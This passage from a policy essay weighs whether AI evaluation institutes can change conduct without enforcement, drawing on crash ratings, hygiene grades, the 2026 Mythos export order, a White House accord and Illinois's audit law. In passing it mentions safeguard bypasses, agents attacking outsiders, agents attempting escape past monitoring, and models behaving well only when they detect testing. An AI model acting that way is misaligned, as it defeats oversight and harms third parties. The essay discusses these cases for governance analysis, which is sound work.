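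New York State is trying one form of body outside ministries, the Center for AI Responsibility and Research. More than 80 researchers will work from their own universities and institutions, using computing from Empire AI, a public-private project, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director* (2026). A minister would find it hard to silence that many researchers at separate institutions. But the center named Wing interim co-director only in November, so it has no record to judge, and university researchers may have trouble getting access to unreleased models or classified questions.

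An institute could also answer to Congress, as the GAO does. The president can't dismiss the GAO's head, who serves a 15-year term. Such an institute could publish a report that embarrassed the White House. But executive agencies might be slow to share secrets with it, and developers might fear that every private finding would end up in a congressional hearing.

Moving the centre would also take time. A new host might have to renegotiate the agreements with five developers and arrange clearances and computers while the staff were still testing models. For the near future, it is probably better to leave the centre at NIST, with its own budget line, a duty to publish and a right to send findings to the White House. GAO reviews could then show Congress whether those measures were enough and, if not, which problem a move out of NIST would need to solve.

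### The UK institute without a statute

The UK institute is also part of a ministry and has no statute, yet it has done much better than the American centre. It has several times the money and more than three times the staff. It contributes to regulators' work and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre. It still publishes, and in 2026 it disclosed its own agents' attacks on outsiders, which an institute under tight political control might have kept secret.

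The British institute has close ties to both the prime minister and the intelligence services. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. So neither closeness to the head of government nor a director with an intelligence background inevitably silences an institute. The British case supports the Americans who want their centre nearer to the president, provided that the centre can still publish.

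An institute therefore doesn't need a statute to have money and influence or to publish reports when ministers want it to. The British record provides much less evidence of what happens when they don't. In 2025 the technology secretary renamed the institute, and the government dropped the institute's work on bias, without an act of Parliament. A later minister could also stop its reports without one. Parliament could ask questions and newspapers could complain, but the institute would have no law of its own to rely on.

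A statute would not be enough by itself either. The Pentagon took its weapons testing reports offline despite a legal duty to post the annual ones. To enforce a duty to publish, somebody outside the ministry, such as a parliamentary committee or a court, must notice when a report is missing and be able to demand it. Without that, a statute would mainly help by forcing ministers who withhold reports to break the law openly, which would deter some of them.

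The American centre needs this help more than the British institute does, because it has already lost its reports and two heads in one year. The House bill would give it a firmer legal basis, but would leave decisions about publication to a director whom the administration could dismiss.

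## Whether information changes conduct without enforcement

An institute can publish an accurate result without changing what anyone does. If tests show that a travel company's browser agent is easy to hijack, the company can still release it if no law forbids doing so and customers keep buying. Supporters of a non-regulatory role therefore have to show that companies and officials often act differently once they have the information.

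### Testing without teeth

The best-known version of this objection is in *Safety first?* (2024), which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published six months after the UK institute opened. One part is titled "Testing without teeth". By then, three of the four major developers had not given the UK institute the access to unreleased models it had requested, despite their earlier promises. Evaluators who did get access could usually only prompt the model, not examine its training data. Developers could also change a model after the test. Small changes can override safety features, so the public might use a different version from the one evaluators had approved.

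The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". It thinks better access would not be enough, because evaluators still couldn't block a release or demand further tests first. It compares this to a drug company that sets the standards for its own trials and sells the drug whatever the regulator thinks.

Officials can ignore a finding as easily as developers can. A test can also make matters worse by making an unsafe product look trustworthy. If the travel company's sales page said "tested by the AI Security Institute before release", the statement would be true even if the institute had found six flaws and the company had fixed only two. A hotel chain might read this as approval and skip its own checks, although the institute has never claimed to certify anything.

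The American institute's early work gives the objection some support. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes the institute's pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it reported on in November 2024. Testers got past the safeguards with publicly known tricks, and the model gave answers it should have withheld. Anthropic had released the model the month before the results came out. But safeguards were weak across the industry and the answers may not have been dangerous enough to justify a delay, so a licensing authority might also have allowed the release.

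### Face recognition tests

The closest precedent for a non-regulatory AI institute is another program at NIST, which has tested face recognition software continuously since 2017. Developers who choose to take part send NIST a working program without its source code, and NIST runs it on photographs they haven't seen. NIST publishes the results, which rank the programs by accuracy and show how they perform on people of different sexes, ages and races. Brookings wants NIST to do the same for general-purpose models.

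NIST's 2018 report covered 127 face recognition programs from 39 developers and used 26.6 million photographs. The best program failed to find the right person in 0.2 percent of searches, down from 4 percent in 2014, even though NIST had no authority over the developers.

NIST attributed most of the improvement to deep neural networks, a new technique that was transforming image recognition everywhere. Developers would probably have adopted it without the tests. No comparable group of developers worked without public rankings, so nobody can tell how much the rankings added. The rankings gave buyers a reliable way to find the better programs, and vendors advertise high rankings, which suggests that buyers care about them.

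The tests have been less successful at protecting people who don't buy the software. In 2019 NIST reported that many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. A police force might choose such a program because it is cheap or works well on average, while the people it misidentifies have no say. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he hadn't committed, after software matched his driving licence photograph with a shop's video. His case shows how a false match can harm someone, but it isn't evidence that the police ignored NIST's report, because the search took place before the report came out.

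Because entry is voluntary, the tests also miss some products. Amazon, which was selling face recognition to police at the time, didn't submit its program for the 2019 report and said that its cloud service didn't suit NIST's method.

### Crash ratings

Two American organisations crash-test cars and rate their safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal regulator, began publishing results in the late 1970s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) belongs to insurers and has no legal powers. Both can get cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't avoid a test by refusing access.

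Crash-test ratings reflect a driver's risk of dying in a real head-on collision. In a 1994 study, Charles Kahane of NHTSA compared belted drivers in the same head-on crash, which removed differences in crash severity, and adjusted for the weight of the cars. The driver whose car had done well in the government's test was 20 to 25 percent less likely to die than the driver whose car had done badly. Tests of AI models have no comparable check yet. For example, nobody seems to have shown that companies suffer fewer successful attacks when they use models that scored better on resistance to hijacking.

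*The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) credits IIHS's ratings with affecting both how cars are designed and which ones people buy, but gives no figures. IIHS unintentionally produced the best evidence about design. In 2012 it began testing crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Only 3 of the first 11 cars earned one of its top two ratings, and manufacturers then strengthened many of their models. In 2016 IIHS ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned the top rating on the driver's side, and only one did well enough to earn that rating again.

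The passenger's side, which IIHS did not rate at first, shows what manufacturers would have done without a rating. They responded to a test they had no legal duty to pass, but several improved only what it measured. An AI developer could similarly train its model to resist the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI used and leave it vulnerable to others. IIHS later added a rating for the passenger's side. An AI institute would need to change its tests much more often, because developers can retrain a model in weeks.

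Crash ratings also supplement enforcement, since every new car must meet federal safety standards and NHTSA can order a recall. The ratings show that information can raise quality above a legal minimum, but not that it can replace the minimum. For most of their history, NHTSA's stars also measured only the protection of people inside the car. IIHS has found that vehicles with hoods more than 40 inches high are about 45 percent more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than low cars with sloping fronts. Buyers who looked only at the stars would not have learned about this risk to other people, and might not have cared about it.

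### Restaurant hygiene grades

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade for hygiene to display in the window. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the change in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Inspection scores rose, and customers became more sensitive to hygiene. Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and estimated that the grades cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 percent. For years this was the standard example of a cheap disclosure rule that worked.

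Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined whether restaurant grade cards had reduced hospital admissions in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital records and new data on reported illnesses. They found that the fall in admissions could not be attributed to the cards. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness would have fallen anyway as the outbreak ended. When they applied the same method to other southern counties, which hadn't changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

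Ho had already found other problems in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which covered more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. In San Diego nearly every restaurant had an A, so diners learned almost nothing from the grade. In New York a restaurant's score poorly predicted its next one, and disputes over grades took inspectors away from more serious hazards.

Grades may still have made restaurants cleaner without a detectable change in hospital admissions, because people also get food poisoning at home. But the re-analysis removes most of the evidence for the best-known health benefit of disclosure. The scheme also wasn't voluntary, since inspectors could enter every kitchen and close the worst.

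### Which conditions hold for AI

These schemes worked best when buyers could see and compare scores while they were choosing, and could switch to a better product. Another condition was that the person choosing was also the person a bad choice would harm, as with a diner who chooses a restaurant and gets sick from the food.

| Condition | Crash ratings | Face recognition tests | Hygiene grades | AI test results |
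|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable scores | Yes, for cars of similar weight | Yes | Weak where inspectors differ | Sometimes, within one assessment |
| Buyers can switch | Yes, with the next car | Yes, with the next contract | Yes, at once | Often, after rebuilding and retesting their systems |
| Result visible at the moment of choice | Yes, on a sticker since 2007 | Only if the buyer looks for it | Yes, in the window | Rarely |
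| The person at risk makes the choice | Usually, though pedestrians don't | Often not | Yes | Yes for errors, no for most serious misuse |

AI could meet the first three conditions. If an institute tested the ten most popular models for hijacking every quarter, a cloud company could list the scores beside its prices. A housing charity choosing a repairs agent would then have roughly the information a car buyer has. The charity would suffer much of the harm from a hijacking, so it would have good reason to prefer the safer model, and developers would have a reason to improve their models.

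The fourth condition fails for the dangers that led governments to set up these institutes. Suppose a safeguard against hacking costs a developer $10 million and prevents $40 million of damage, of which $3 million would fall on the developer's own customers. Even perfectly informed customers would pay only up to $3 million extra for the safer model, or a little more if they cared about strangers. The developer would lose about $7 million by adding the safeguard. Clearer evaluation scores wouldn't make up that loss, but a legal duty or the threat of lawsuits might still lead the developer to add the safeguard.

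Public scores for safeguards can also attract criminals, who might well look for the model least likely to refuse. Demand therefore won't push every developer in the same direction, as it does with car safety, where no buyer wants the most dangerous car. This doesn't make all such scores harmful, since criminals can also find a weak model by trial and error.

Information can still help third parties protect themselves. A hospital that learns that hacking has become cheaper can secure its backups even if no developer changes a model. Warnings are therefore still worth issuing, even though the case for relying on the market to make models safe for third parties is weak.

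### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The American government interfered with three releases in June 2026, so officials sometimes act on what they learn about a model. The US centre played only a small part in these decisions.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

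The warning that led to the order came from a private company. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed this on to officials. Anthropic replied that the trick was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

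Other accounts differ about why the government acted. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the government hasn't published the order.

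CAISI's own tests seem to have had little influence, although its then director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. According to Transformer, those competing to shape the outcome included the president's chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

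On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again (Gold, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*). The department lifted the remaining controls four days later. Lutnick said that the department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). He didn't say who had done the analysis, but Fall had taken part in technical meetings with the company, so his centre may have had more influence on ending the controls than on imposing them.

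The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". The government later approved a wider release, and Transformer describes CAISI's part in this decision, too, as peripheral.

These events weaken the claim that officials will naturally act on good test results. A chief executive's message apparently achieved within days what a government laboratory's results did not. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the trick gave users anything that rival models didn't already offer. Officials could have asked CAISI, which had agreements with the main American developers, to try the trick on several models. A short published comparison would have helped the public judge whether the order was sensible, and it might have embarrassed either side.

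### The influence of the UK institute

Transformer gives the UK institute more credit, because the institute contributes to regulators' work and has found flaws that developers list in their system cards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that it would be good for the United States "to be able to do stuff that UK AISI does". CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* also places the UK institute ahead of other countries' institutes.

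Government testers' access to AI models has improved since the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised it in 2024. By 2025, OpenAI was giving the UK AI Security Institute special tools and letting it test OpenAI's safeguards every week. Companies' refusal to give access was not permanent, even though Parliament had passed no law requiring it. The Security Institute's skill probably helped, as did its reputation for finding flaws that companies wanted to fix.

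The evidence includes no case of a developer postponing a release because the institute asked it to. Such a case might be secret, or the institute might never have asked. Still, reported repairs and good relations show only that developers act on advice when the burden is modest. Advice would be harder to follow if a fault would take six months to fix and were discovered a week before a rival's launch.

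### Private evaluators

Some private evaluators are quicker than governments. By March 2025 the security firm Enkrypt AI had reported that DeepSeek's R1 was more likely than comparable American models to produce harmful material and malicious code. CAISI published its DeepSeek assessment about six months later. A business choosing a model that spring would have learned more from Enkrypt AI, although a security firm has an interest in finding dangers.

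Like institutes, private evaluators need the developer's permission to test a model that isn't public, and the developer often pays them too. Many evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current tests suit companies better than they suit the public or regulators. Companies tend to examine performance and whatever might damage their reputation.

Frazier's consortium would copy the funding model of IIHS, which insurers have paid for since 1959. They benefit from honest tests because they pay for the crashes. Something similar could reduce the third-party problem in AI. An insurer that covers 500 hospitals against cyberattacks loses money when any model helps an attacker, so it has reason to pay for tests even if the hospitals never use that model. It could also lower premiums for hospitals with better defences. It could raise a developer's premiums only if it also insured the developer,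 and Frazier wrote in 2023 as though a real market for AI insurance had yet to form.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Crowell & Moring saw it as a move away from the government scrutiny that Trump had ordered in June and towards what he called "self-policing". Each company agreed to four kinds of oversight:

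- controls that monitor models during training and use, including for unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same things;
- an independent board committee that receives the reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. According to the Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, the document says laws or regulations could later include these measures. Kumari noted in *US AI accord* that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. One company could hire a demanding laboratory to attack its models while another paid an accountancy firm to read its policies, and both could say they had complied.

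The companies met government officials on 3 December and set some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

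These dates make the accord easier to check than most corporate promises. In January a journalist can ask all six companies to name their auditors. But the White House's account of the meeting doesn't mention publishing the auditors' reports or penalizing companies that miss a date. If an auditor found that a developer's monitoring missed half of its agents' escape attempts, the board would find out, but the developer's customers might not.

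### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028 under Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law defines large developers as those that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls Illinois the first American state to require such audits. WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough, but Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says New York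 requires none.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all material reasonably needed for the job, including unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

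Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, said in the article on WTOP's site that the audit checks whether a company follows its own framework. This is the audit's main weakness, because a company could promise four steps and complete them all, and the model might still be, in his words, "a risky thing to have out in the world". TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards.

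The fines are also small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is 0.6 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.015 percent for one with $20 billion, far below the 3 percent the European Commission can impose. A large developer may worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits, since Cooley warns that audit findings could become evidence in court.

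| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | What the tester examines | What the public sees | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation institute | The government, though developers control access to unreleased models | Mainly what a model can do | What ministers allow | The developer may ignore it |
| Private evaluator | Often the developer | Whatever the two sides agree, or any public model | Depends on the contract | The developer may ignore it |
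| White House accord | The developer | Whether its controls and monitoring work | No known promise to publish | The auditor reports to a board committee |
| Illinois law | The developer, within independence rules | Whether it follows the law and its own framework | A summary and a redacted report | The state may seek a fine |

### Whether advice should replace legal duties

The first argument for relying on advice is that people know little about advanced AI. Frazier argues for "information before regulation", because rules written too early may protect established companies or drive laboratories abroad. Illinois's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would miss a small biological model, however dangerous, whereas an institute could decide to test it next week. Audits are also slow. If a developer skips a safety review in March 2028 and its auditor reports it the following January, the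 public might not find out until February 2029. By then, open-weight models might have the same abilities.

Duties may also make companies more guarded. A developer that expects its audit report to be used in court will probably ask lawyers to read every sentence. Overlapping rules could also waste effort, and CEPA worries that governments will develop competing standards for the same tests.

These are good reasons to write duties carefully, but they don't show that advice can replace them. Rost borrows a three-part account of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Somebody must be able to see what a company did, and a competent body must be able to demand an explanation and impose consequences. An institute can provide much of that visibility and can ask for an explanation, but it can't impose consequences, which matter most when a company profits from a risk that other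 people bear.

Enforcement also has limits. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, the results could mislead a licensed auditor as easily as a government scientist. A regulator with the power to inspect a company would still need someone to develop a valid test.

Voluntary advice and legal duties can support each other. Illinois requires developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national standards and industry practices. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to following the US centre's ten incident practices. The practices remain voluntary, but if the developer then switches off its monitors, it has broken its own framework and may face a fine. The centre would have made the law more effective without giving an order. A developer could avoid this risk by promising less, but customers and rivals could see that in its public framework.

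The institute could also help auditors by publishing test methods and explaining which conclusions the results support. This would partly address TechNet's complaint that standards are missing. If two Illinois auditors used the same hijacking test, they could produce comparable scores, which they might not do otherwise.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants to go further and give the UK's evaluation institute and other regulators the power to compel access and block releases. It expects effective AI regulation to cost at least as much as established safety regulators do, typically more than £100 million a year, and suggests that industry might have to pay. UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute more recently still included possible powers to block unsafe models, but also warned policymakers against relying on evaluations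 alone. That warning applies to a licensing authority too, because a regulator that blocked every model with a high hacking score might also keep those models from the people who defend hospitals against cyberattacks.

It would be better to give enforcement powers to a body other than the institute. Governments could require large developers to report serious incidents, admit qualified testers and publish audit results, and leave enforcement to a regulator or an attorney general. Companies that wanted help would still talk to the institute, though they might be more guarded if it shared everything with the enforcer. Advice alone is a reasonable choice for ordinary faults that customers notice and that cost them money, such as an AI agent booking the wrong plumber for a repair, but a poor one for a model that helps someone attack a hospital, because the hospital may not be the developer's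 customer.

Congress may soon have to choose between these approaches. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would require independent audits under a uniform national standard, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Illinois would let developers follow federal rules instead of its own, but only if the federal rules included audits at least as strict as the state's.
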